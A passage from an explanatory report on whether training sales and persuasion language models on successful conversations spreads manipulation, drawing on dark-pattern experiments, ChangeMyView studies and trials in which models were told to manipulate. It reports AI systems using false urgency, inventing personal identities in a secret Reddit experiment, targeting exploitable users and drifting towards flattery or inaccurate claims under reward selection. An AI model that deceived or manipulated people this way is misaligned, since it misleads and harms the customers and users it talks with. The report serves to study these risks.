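An 80 per cent cue removes only about a fifth of the false credit and produces less than a third of the extra pressure on susceptible customers that a perfect cue would. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives a more optimistic view of correcting for hidden factors. In its experiments, an agent that used a noisy stand-in for the hidden factor kept its reward high as the factor's influence grew, while an ordinary agent's reward fell. How much a stand-in helps must depend on how noisy it is.

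### What the model would have to read

Readiness to buy seems fairly easy to detect. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, studied 11,627 sales calls made by a European telecommunications firm. They trained a language model to decide from the transcript when a seller should give up. When allowed to quit after 60 or 90 seconds, the model kept 130 of the 132 sales in the test calls and cut total calling time by 36 per cent. The salespeople were worse at judging when to quit. They relied heavily on a few obvious phrases, especially "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which customers rarely said early on.

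*Sell More, Play Less* (2026), which presents a test of language models' selling skill, also describes buying intent as fairly explicit in sales dialogue. Its classifier was trained on 19,178 real marketing conversations labelled by experts. Those labels cover whole conversations, though, while a model choosing its next reply has only the conversation so far. Manzoor and colleagues' result is more relevant here, but recognising a hopeless call is easier than telling an eager customer from a wavering one.

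There is better evidence that people differ in their susceptibility to persuasion than that a model can detect the difference. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin, Anand and colleagues, 2017) found that emotional arguments were more convincing to conscientious, open and agreeable people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked people to report their beliefs after each message from a persuasive language model. One group of 44 people barely changed their beliefs, while another group of 40 shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. But the researchers formed these groups from the shifts themselves, and each person discussed only one claim, so the people who shifted may have cared less about the claim they discussed.

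Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a model can infer about people who don't describe themselves. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in four countries, removed messages in which users stated details such as their age or gender, and had a language model infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, where 1 is perfect. The first 5 per cent of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. But the errors followed stereotypes. The model mistook half of the women for men and correctly identified no users aged 45 or over. If the susceptible customers were older, a model this poor at recognising them would have trouble targeting them by age.

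Personality may be even harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports that when three language models inferred personality from interview transcripts, their results agreed poorly with validated personality tests.

These studies asked models to name a trait, which targeting doesn't require. A model trained on sales calls only has to link some feature of the conversation, such as a customer mentioning that they live alone or apologising for asking questions, to the replies that came before a sale. It could learn that link without any accurate idea of the customer's personality. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), models learned to single out exploitable users from background cues even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were exploitable.

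A model needs enough examples to learn such a link from a single round of filtering, and the 10,000 calls contain only 120 sales in which a seller pressed a susceptible customer. If those customers reveal their susceptibility through many different cues, each cue may appear in only a few calls. The auditor also has difficulty finding the link, because the targeting shows up only when they sort the calls by the right cue, which they may not know.

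## Do flattery, pressure and deception win the outcomes that are selected?

Filtering by outcome makes false deadlines more common only if conversations that use them succeed more often than those that don't, which depends partly on how people respond to such tactics. Some researchers randomly choose who is exposed to a tactic, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the tactic. Others search records of real conversations for habits associated with success, but part of that association may come from differences between listeners.

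Filtering by outcome favors tactics that are correlated with success, whether or not they cause it. But a tactic that causes success is more likely to keep spreading if a firm repeats the selection on its model's own calls.

### Purchases

The clearest randomised evidence comes from web pages. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) examines interfaces that confuse users, hide the option they want or manipulate them into a choice. Slides with the same title (Strahilevitz, 2022) describe two experiments on large samples weighted to resemble American adult internet users.

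In the first, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then told them that they had a heightened concern for privacy and that the study had signed them up for a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free trial. Participants could accept or decline. The researchers explained at the end that this was a deception.

One group saw a mildly manipulative version. Its first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", with no button to decline. Anyone who chose "Other options" had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added up to three more screens of text with ten-second countdowns, then a final prompt where choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

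| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The mild version therefore had a lift of about 2.4 and the aggressive one about 3.8, or 3.4 counting the people who quit. If a tenth of a firm's records used the mild version, keeping only the acceptances would raise that share to about 21 per cent. The same tenth of aggressive records would rise to 30 per cent, or 27 if the firm also had records of the people who quit.

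The aggressive version worsened the moods only of people who declined. People who accepted were in much the same mood whichever version they saw, and just as willing to take part in another study. A firm that kept only the acceptances would discard most of the evidence that its methods upset people.

These figures measure the combined effect of several tactics. The aggressive version used delay, loaded wording and a misleading button, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. The second experiment, with 3,777 participants, varied the tactics separately. Half the participants also faced a confusing double negative after making their choice: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Of these, 33.4 per cent answered yes, which signed them up. Only half of those who answered yes later said they had accepted the plan.

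The other half had bought something without knowing it, and a filter that selects for acceptance would count them as successes. The equivalent in a sales office would be a seller who asks a confusing question at the end of the call and records the customer's "yes" as consent.

The second experiment also included a message similar to the broadband seller's invented deadline. It told participants to "ACT FAST" because only three trial memberships were left and the offer would expire in 60 seconds. People who saw this message were in a better mood than the control group. This doesn't show whether false deadlines increase sales, but it does suggest that a firm can't count on customers' annoyance to expose the tactic.

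The price of the plan made little difference to how many people accepted it. At $8.99 a month 19.8 per cent accepted, and at $38.99 17.3 per cent did, a gap that could be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of those who accepted said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the first month, though Strahilevitz thinks this probably overstates how many would.

The effect of the manipulative designs also varied with education.

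| Education | Accepted in the control condition | Accepted with manipulative designs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% | 1.4 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 17.8% | 22.0% | 1.2 |

This is the targeting problem with real people, and here the susceptible customers are the less educated ones. The first experiment partly supports this. Less educated people were more likely to accept under both manipulative versions, but after the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics, this held only for the mild version.

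*Dark patterns in online shopping* also describes a randomised test in an imaginary shop selling a single product. Every manipulative design made people's purchases more impulsive than the control did. Neither project involved conversation, and nobody in the imaginary shop was spending their own money. The effects could be smaller on a phone call, because the customer can argue back or hang up, or larger, because the seller can adapt to what the customer says.

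### Advice from sellers on commission

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, ran field experiments with life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions. These products were "strictly dominated", meaning that another product would have been better for customers whatever their tastes. The agents also went along with the mistaken beliefs of uninformed customers.

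In an earlier version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) found that when a rule made agents disclose their commission on one product, they responded by recommending other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover.

This is good evidence of what sellers do, but it doesn't show whether bad advice sells better than good advice. The agents had money at stake and presumably believed that bad advice earned them more. But they earn more commission on each sale of an expensive product, so they have a reason to recommend it even if it is somewhat harder to sell.

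When bad advice is this common, its lift matters less. Suppose agents give it in 90 per cent of conversations. If it doubled the chance of a sale (a lift of 2), it would appear in 95 per cent of the successful conversations. If it halved the chance, it would still appear in 82 per cent of them. In either case, a model that copied the successful conversations would give bad advice most of the time, and so would one that copied all the conversations.

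A firm would add to the problem if it ranked conversations by the value of the premium instead of by whether a sale took place. Anagol and colleagues report that the agents appeared to focus on maximising the premiums customers paid, because their commissions depended on those premiums. The top-ranked conversations would be the ones in which the agents had succeeded.

### Changed minds

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes awards the commenter who changed it a mark called a delta and explains how and why it changed. Developers can therefore collect comments already labelled as successful.

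In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. To compare style rather than subject, they paired each argument that won a delta with the most similarly worded one that failed in the same discussion. This gave them 3,456 pairs, plus 807 more for testing their predictions.

The winning arguments were longer, included more links to outside sources, used calmer language and introduced words that were not in the original post. A prediction based only on the number of words picked the winning opening reply about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Comparing the reply's wording with the original post raised this to about 65 per cent.

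Some apparent advantages may come from length alone. Winning replies used more hedges, such as "it could be", and more positive words. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter, the difference in hedges was no longer significant, and winning replies used fewer positive words than losing ones. The advantages of links and calm wording remained. Cutting a reply can remove an important part of its argument, so this test isn't decisive either.

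On ChangeMyView, commenters who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often, but those who replied five times succeeded only about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times succeeded. These figures may not show that pressure fails for a seller who asks a fifth time after four refusals. Exchanges often get that long because the poster is unconvinced, and some of those posters may have been people whom no reply would have persuaded.

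Some commenters also succeeded partly because they commented early. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The pattern held among people commenting for the first time, so experience doesn't explain it. Early commenters' habits could therefore seem more persuasive than they are, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of their findings are causal.

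Selecting people instead of conversations gives similar results. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares the forum's most successful persuaders with users who were equally active but less persuasive. The top persuaders were more likely to cite outside evidence and to reason in moral terms. They also wrote longer comments, used less informal language, and replied back and forth more. This is encouraging for a developer who trains a model to imitate the best persuaders, although "moral reasoning" could include a fair argument about harm or an attempt to make someone feel guilty.

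In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for something closer to agreement by measuring how far apart the poster and the commenter were on the values both had mentioned. They used a language model to rate comments on 19 basic values, such as achievement and concern for others.

The distance in the first exchange didn't predict success. Over the full conversation, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 32 per cent lower odds of a delta. Successful commenters also tended to start with more compatible values, judged by what they wrote in other discussions, but each standard deviation of lower compatibility was associated with only about 8 per cent lower odds.

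A commenter might bring the values closer by finding common ground or by telling the poster what they want to hear, and the measure can't separate the two. The final comparison also includes values the poster expressed later, so the gap might close because the poster was already changing their mind. Commenters didn't need to depart further from the values they usually expressed to argue successfully, which is some evidence against wholesale pandering. Closeness in values also didn't distinguish the 226 frequent delta winners from 226 people who had won none. Selecting conversations might therefore favour apparent agreement where selecting speakers would not.

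ChangeMyView is an unusually favourable place for honest argument. Posters volunteer to hear objections, other commenters can point out a falsehood, and moderators monitor the discussion. A firm can't assume that links and calm wording would help as much on a cold call.

### Donations

*Persuasion for Good*, by Wang and colleagues, is a collection of 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to the charity Save the Children. *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that 54 per cent of the people being persuaded donated, and that the average gift was 35 cents.

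Shi and colleagues used these conversations to build a persuasive dialogue system, which they rewarded for using a recognised persuasion strategy. They cite Wang and colleagues for the view that strategies such as emotional appeals are effective, but they don't compare donation rates with and without such appeals, so their paper gives no estimate of how much the appeals increase donations. An emotional appeal for a children's charity may also be entirely honest, since an accurate description of a child's situation can be upsetting.

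The donation rate limits how much a filter could increase any tactic's share. A developer who kept only the conversations that ended in a gift would keep 54 per cent of all conversations, so no tactic's share could grow by more than a factor of 1.85 (1 divided by 0.54) in one round. If guilt-tripping appeared in 10 per cent of conversations and all of those ended in a gift, its share would rise to 18.5 per cent.

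### Manipulation by language models

Studies of language models are closer to the sales model's situation, because in them a machine talks with a person. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned people to talk to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or to read cards with one-sided arguments. The model had the same kind of hidden goal in two versions of the conversation. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

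In the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, including false urgency, false promises and appeals to guilt. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they strengthened or reversed people's opinions on policy, or got them to sign a petition. Both did better than the cards on these measures.

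Explicit instructions to manipulate did help on some measures outside policy. They strengthened more people's existing preferences between investments and reversed more people's preferences between health supplements, but they did not significantly increase the number of people who put bonus money into their chosen investment. A non-significant difference can hide a small effect, and the two versions differed not only in how many manipulative tactics they used but also in their instructions, since only one was told not to deceive. Still, more than tripling the rate of manipulative replies brought no clear gain on policy.

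*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with a similar result. People shifted towards harmful choices when an AI had a hidden objective, and adding explicit psychological strategies made the AI only slightly more effective.

One possible explanation is that the models were already persuasive without manipulative tactics, so adding them made little difference. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models persuaded people mainly by giving replies rich in facts.

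In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less influence, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings or sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations within conversations, not corrected for the number of tests. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

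If the correlations hold, keeping only those conversations that changed opinions would make appeals to fear and guilt less common and disparagement and induced doubt more common, perhaps with little change in how common these tactics are overall.

Shen and colleagues tested the link between manipulation and influence more directly. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

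The researchers then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Whether a detector found any unethical persuasion strategy was almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief change (−0.02). Other measures of manipulation and dishonesty did no better. Only a general rating of how persuasive the model was correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

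This doesn't prove that manipulation fails, for two reasons. The researchers measured the size of the change regardless of its direction, so a conversation that backfired counted as much as one that worked. The detectors may also have made many mistakes, which would make a real link look weaker.

### Flattery

The evidence is weakest for flattery. None of the experiments described above randomly assigned flattery and compared the outcomes, and the eight tactics Akbulut and colleagues counted do not include it. A restaurant could run such a test by having waiters compliment customers at a random half of its tables and comparing the tips.

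The indirect evidence is mixed. Indian insurance agents with money at stake were sycophantic, agreeing with customers' mistaken beliefs, but this doesn't show that agreeing won them sales. On ChangeMyView, shared values were associated with changed minds, but positive wording was not once the researchers controlled for length. A positive tone also didn't clearly help on the crisis line that Zhang and colleagues studied. Agreement, shared values and positive language are not the same as compliments, however. The effect of praise probably also depends on which outcome is selected, since praise that doesn't change someone's opinion might still get a high rating if they enjoy hearing it.

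### How the outcomes compare

Manipulation produced the largest measured gains when it made refusing slow or confusing and researchers counted any acceptance as a success. It seemed to help much less when people had to change their opinion and, on ChangeMyView, explain why. This comparison is rough because the studies tested different tactics on different people. But it suggests that selecting demonstrations by sales is riskier when a sale requires only a quick "yes" than when it requires a decision the customer can explain.

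| Outcome | What went with success | Size of the effect | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing up for a paid plan | Loaded wording and a hidden refusal option | 26% against 11%, a lift of 2.4 | Randomised, but on web pages |
| Signing up for a paid plan | The same, plus delays and a misleading button | 42% against 11%, a lift of 3.8 (3.4 counting people who quit) | Randomised, but the tactics can't be separated |
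| Signing up for a paid plan | A confusing double negative | 33.4% accepted, half of them apparently unaware | Randomised, but on web pages |
| Buying life insurance | Unknown; agents favoured unsuitable products and agreed with mistaken beliefs | Effect on sales not measured | Field experiments on what agents advise |
| Changing a view on Reddit | Longer replies, links and calmer wording | Length alone picks the winner in about 60% of pairs | Correlation in matched pairs |
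| Changing a view on Reddit | Closer values over the whole conversation | 32% lower odds per standard deviation of distance | Correlation; cause and effect may run either way |
| Giving to charity | Emotional appeals, according to Shi and colleagues | No figure | Weak; a remark without a comparison |
| Changing a belief or choice after talking to an AI | Instructions to manipulate, on a few measures | No significant gain on policy; some gains in finance and health | Randomised, but the instructions differed in several ways |
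| Changing a belief after talking to an AI | Detected manipulation did not help | Correlation of −0.02 with the size of the change | Correlation; the detectors may be inaccurate |
| Tips and liking | Compliments not tested | No figure | Unknown from these studies |

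## What happened when models were trained to copy successful conversations?

Two research teams have trained language models on successful attempts at persuasion and then tested them on new people. Both teams defined success as a changed opinion, and manipulation seemed to help relatively little in changing opinions. In one experiment, the training made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive. In the other, the trained model changed fewer people's opinions than models without the training. The implications of each result for manipulation depend on what the models were copying.

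### Nine thousand persuasive conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group talked to a model about something unrelated, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect was the difference in points between the two groups' final ratings.

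The first experiment supplied training data for the second. Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded every conversation held by six models whose average effect fell short of what OpenAI's GPT-4o had achieved with a single written message. For the remaining conversations, they predicted each participant's final rating from the initial rating, the issue and personal details such as age, education and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction. That left 10,302 conversations, and they trained on 9,270 of them.

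This filter is more careful than a sales office's because it gives a model less credit for persuading someone who is easily persuaded. If people of a certain age or party generally agreed quickly, the prediction would account for that. The filter still can't correct for unrecorded traits or luck. Under the ceiling on outcome filtering, keeping a quarter of the eligible conversations could make any tactic at most four times as common.

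AI models wrote the persuasive side of all these conversations, so the experiment tested outcome filtering but not copying people. Some habits of human sellers, such as asking a fifth time after four refusals, may have been very rare in the pool.

The team fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on the selected conversations. It compared these with versions of the same models trained only on ordinary chat.

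They also tried a method that uses outcomes without copying successful conversations. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, successful or not, to predict from part of a conversation how persuasive it would turn out to be. Such a predictor is called a reward model. Each time a participant sent a message, the Llama model drafted 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

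| Training | Effect of Llama 8B, in points | Effect of Llama 405B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model picks each reply | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both methods | 9.1 | 9.9 |

To see what the models were doing differently, the team counted the factual claims in each conversation and had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each claim from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The next table gives the average change from each method across both Llama models.

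| Method | Persuasion | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 percentage points |
| Reward model | +2.32 points | +1.15 | −2.22 percentage points |

The persuasion and accuracy figures in Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint are the same as those in the paper published in *Science*.

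### Were the fine-tuned models more honest?

The Llama models became more truthful after training on the most persuasive conversations, but this may well have been because they were copying a more accurate model. GPT-4o had held about three-quarters of the conversations that survived the first cut, and 85 per cent of its claims in the first experiment were accurate, compared with 71 and 77 per cent for the two Llama models with only ordinary chat training. Imitating GPT-4o would probably have made the Llama models more accurate even if the team had picked the conversations at random. A model trained on a random sample of the same pool would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

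The models' instructions also seem to have differed. In most conditions, the team told each model to follow one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or citing evidence. The paper's supplement lists these strategies for models with ordinary training and models with only the reward model, but not for the fine-tuned models, and the participant counts are consistent with this. If the fine-tuned models had only a general instruction to persuade, the comparison mixes the effects of training and instructions. In the same experiment, conversations with only the general instruction ended about half a point below the average across the eight strategies, so fine-tuning could have increased persuasion by somewhat more than 0.26 points.

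Accuracy is also a narrow measure of honesty. A false claim may be a mistake instead of a lie, and a model can flatter or frighten people without saying anything false. The fact-checks cover neither tactic, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning made either more common.

### Why copying the winners did so little

In this experiment, success depended only weakly on which strategy the model used.

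The best of the eight strategies was to have the model present facts and evidence. In the conversations with GPT-4o, which made up most of the pool, participants who heard this strategy ended with an average rating of 71.8, compared with 69.7 across all eight. But the final ratings of people who had started at the same rating had a standard deviation of about 16 points, judging by the published margins of error, so a two-point advantage is easily obscured.

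If the variation follows a bell curve, about 29 per cent of the evidence-based conversations would fall in the top quarter. These conversations would then rise from 12.5 per cent of the pool to about 14.6 per cent of the training data. The strategy with the worst results, in which the model was told to draw out the participant's views before arguing, would fall from 12.5 to about 11.3 per cent. So the 9,270 "highly persuasive" conversations were probably much like the ones the team left out.

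This rough calculation covers only the broad strategies, and a particular phrase or type of argument could have had a much higher lift. Still, it fits the small change in persuasion. It also suggests that a filter based on opinion ratings may spread manipulation slowly because it's bad at finding what works.

The reward model is less affected by this noise. It learns from failures as well as successes, and its predictions draw on data from thousands of participants, so one person's odd reaction has little effect. The team also used it at every turn to pick the best of 12 drafts. This can make a kind of reply up to 12 times as common at that turn, whereas keeping the top quarter of conversations can make it at most four times as common. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model could do better still, because theirs chose only among replies that followed the same strategy.

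Accuracy didn't fall in every case. When the team used reward models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained extensively, accuracy didn't change significantly and persuasion rose by an average of only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

### Did false claims do the persuading?

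Across the experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were full of facts, or of statements that looked like facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to use evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling made no difference, and appealing to the participant's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction.

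More claims often meant a larger share of inaccurate ones. With the evidence instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also used statistical predictions to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, across every combination of model, instruction and training. These contained an average of 22.5 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent for all conversations. That is very roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

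A developer who filtered such a mixed pool strictly could therefore end up with much less accurate training data. The filter for the Llama models apparently had no such effect, because most of their training conversations came from one fairly accurate model, whereas the 500 came from the most persuasive combinations.

The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Llama 405B when told to use fabricated information with the same model when told to use real evidence. The instruction to fabricate lowered persuasion by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But it lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about how well fabrication persuades.

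Among conditions with similar numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less so. This may be partly because weak models make more mistakes and also argue less well. Overall, the evidence favours the view that false claims were a by-product of making many claims quickly.

That is only mildly reassuring, because a filter that favours conversations full of claims can still bring in falsehoods that persuaded nobody.

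### Copying the comments that changed minds

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied something closer to the problem of human demonstrations, because their model learned from comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their short, anonymous paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the experiment.

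The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned a delta.

| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95 per cent interval |
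|---|---|---|
| Several models, given the post only | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Several models, also given personal details | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| People on the forum | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The model trained to copy successful comments did about three times as well as people on the forum, but only about half as well as the models without that training. If the treatments were about equal in size, with 159 posts each, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the models about 4 per cent of the time.

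Neither comparison isolates the effect of selecting successful comments. The fine-tuned model may have beaten people simply because it was GPT-4o, since the models without this fine-tuning beat people by more. The experiment did not include a version of GPT-4o trained on a random sample of the forum's comments, which would have shown what selecting the successful ones added.

The fine-tuned model may also have lost to the others for reasons unrelated to its training data. It competed against a combination of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 405B. In every treatment, the system drafted 16 replies and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Drafts from several models may have given the judge better options. The tournament also meant that every treatment involved selection. If the judge tends to pick drafts that use a certain tactic, choosing one draft in 16 can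 make that tactic up to 16 times as common in the posted comments as in the drafts.

Another possible explanation is that people were poor examples to copy. Fine-tuning on human comments makes GPT-4o write more like people, and most people on the forum are less persuasive than the untuned models were. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), paid raters compared AI-written replies with human comments that had changed someone's mind on the same forum. They found the AI's replies more agreeable and overwhelmingly preferred them. The raters hadn't posted the original opinions, so their preference is only weak evidence that the AI's replies would have changed more minds.

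The success rates are less reliable than they appear in the table. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If some kinds of comment made posters more likely to delete their posts, the comparison is distorted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, or just under 8 per cent. The higher rates in the paper probably depend partly on which posts the team counted.

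### Invented lives

The accounts deceived people. Different accounts posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, a former surrogate mother, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. In 43 per cent of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own to support its argument. Software had written the comments, so any claim to be a veteran or an immigrant was false. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, and 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws or research. They also looked for passages likely to trigger mental shortcuts, such as those that played on readers' feelings,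 which appeared in 20 per cent of comments.

These figures can't show whether training on successful comments increased deception. The public release doesn't identify the treatment behind each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could measure tactics only across all three treatments combined. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities came from the treatment that used personal details, but the released comments can't confirm it. The instructions may also have encouraged dishonesty. According to The Decoder, they included a false statement that users had consented to the study and an assurance that the models didn't need to worry about ethics.

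The invented identities do point to a danger in copying even honest people. A nurse who mentions her job in an argument about hospitals is offering relevant evidence, but a model that learns from her to open with "I'm a nurse" is deceiving its reader. If such openings help people win deltas, outcome filtering will make them more common.

This could have affected the fine-tuned model in particular. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI accounts relied more on outside sources, relative to personal experience, than human commenters on the forum did. A model trained to write like those commenters might therefore have invented experiences more often than the other models. That is a guess, and testing it would require the missing labels.

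The team contacted the moderators only in March 2025, after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum in April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that they could not have done the study openly and that its importance justified doing it. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

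Retraction Watch reports that the moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer considered legal action, and the university said the results would not be published. The short paper, which the team wrote while the experiment was still running, therefore remains the main evidence on how the fine-tuned model performed.

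### The missing comparison

Neither team counted the manipulative tactics used by a model trained on successful human conversations and compared them with those of a model trained on an unselected sample of the same conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues filtered their training data carefully and measured accuracy, but their models copied other AIs rather than people. The Zurich researchers did train a model to copy people, but they didn't report its tactics separately for each treatment.

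The broadband firm could run the missing experiment with its existing records by training one model on the 1,650 calls that ended in a sale and another on 1,650 calls drawn at random from all 10,000. The two sets should be the same size because the StarCraft agents got worse when filtering left them with too little data. Both models would need the same instructions, and no judge or reward model should choose among their replies.

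The firm would then count false deadlines in each model's calls. If filtering raised the rate from 10 to 18.2 per cent, as expected with a lift of 2, about 280 calls per model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a lift of 1.2, the firm would need about 4,900 calls per model. To catch any targeting, it would also have to compare the models separately for different kinds of customer. Because the count depends on what the model says, paid volunteers who know about the experiment could play the customers, provided they behave enough like real ones.

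## Does selecting for positive reactions teach flattery?

Developers can also select conversations that earned positive reactions, such as a heart, a thumbs-up, a laugh or a high rating. Of all the outcomes they might choose, these seem the most likely to reward flattery. The experiments on purchases, donations and opinions didn't test compliments between people. But several teams have trained AI models on reactions like these, and others have measured what tends to earn them.

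A good rating can reward either warmth or misleading agreement. Suppose a broadband customer wrongly believes that fibre doesn't work in old houses. A warm seller says that lots of people worry about this, then explains that fibre works fine in them. Another seller agrees with the customer and signs them up for a slower plan. Either way, the customer may give the call five stars. Warmth is a matter of tone, and many people want it, whereas misleading agreement leaves someone with a false belief or encourages a bad decision. Only misleading agreement fits the usual definition of sycophancy, but some tests count warmth as well.

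### Chatbots that learned to be cheerful

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted chatbots to learn from signs of enjoyment in what people typed, rather than from ratings. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. A reply scored higher if the person's mood improved, if they wrote more, or if they laughed, measured by the number of "ha"s they typed. It also scored higher if it asked a question or stayed close in meaning to what the person had said.

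The team then trained new bots on these fixed records with offline reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for departing from ordinary language, the bots asked a question on every turn and made each message as long as possible, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?". When the researchers added this penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became polite, supportive and cheerful. The scoring did not reward a cheerful tone. Jaques and colleagues presume that cheerful replies had drawn good reactions in the records.

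These bots drew better reactions than the model they started from, but people didn't rate the conversations any higher. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) followed up with 45,179 pairs of messages in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Their bots again drew more positive sentiment and laughter from users, but this time the overall ratings fell. The starting model averaged 16.0 out of 35 for qualities such as fluency and empathy, while the best bot trained on a mix of the rewards averaged 12.2. The trained bots repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had settled on a narrow range of lines that had drawn good reactions.

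Both studies measured warmth in small talk, and neither team checked whether the bots agreed with false claims. Users could also vote replies up or down, but did so too rarely for the votes to help much in training.

### Hearts on one message in a thousand

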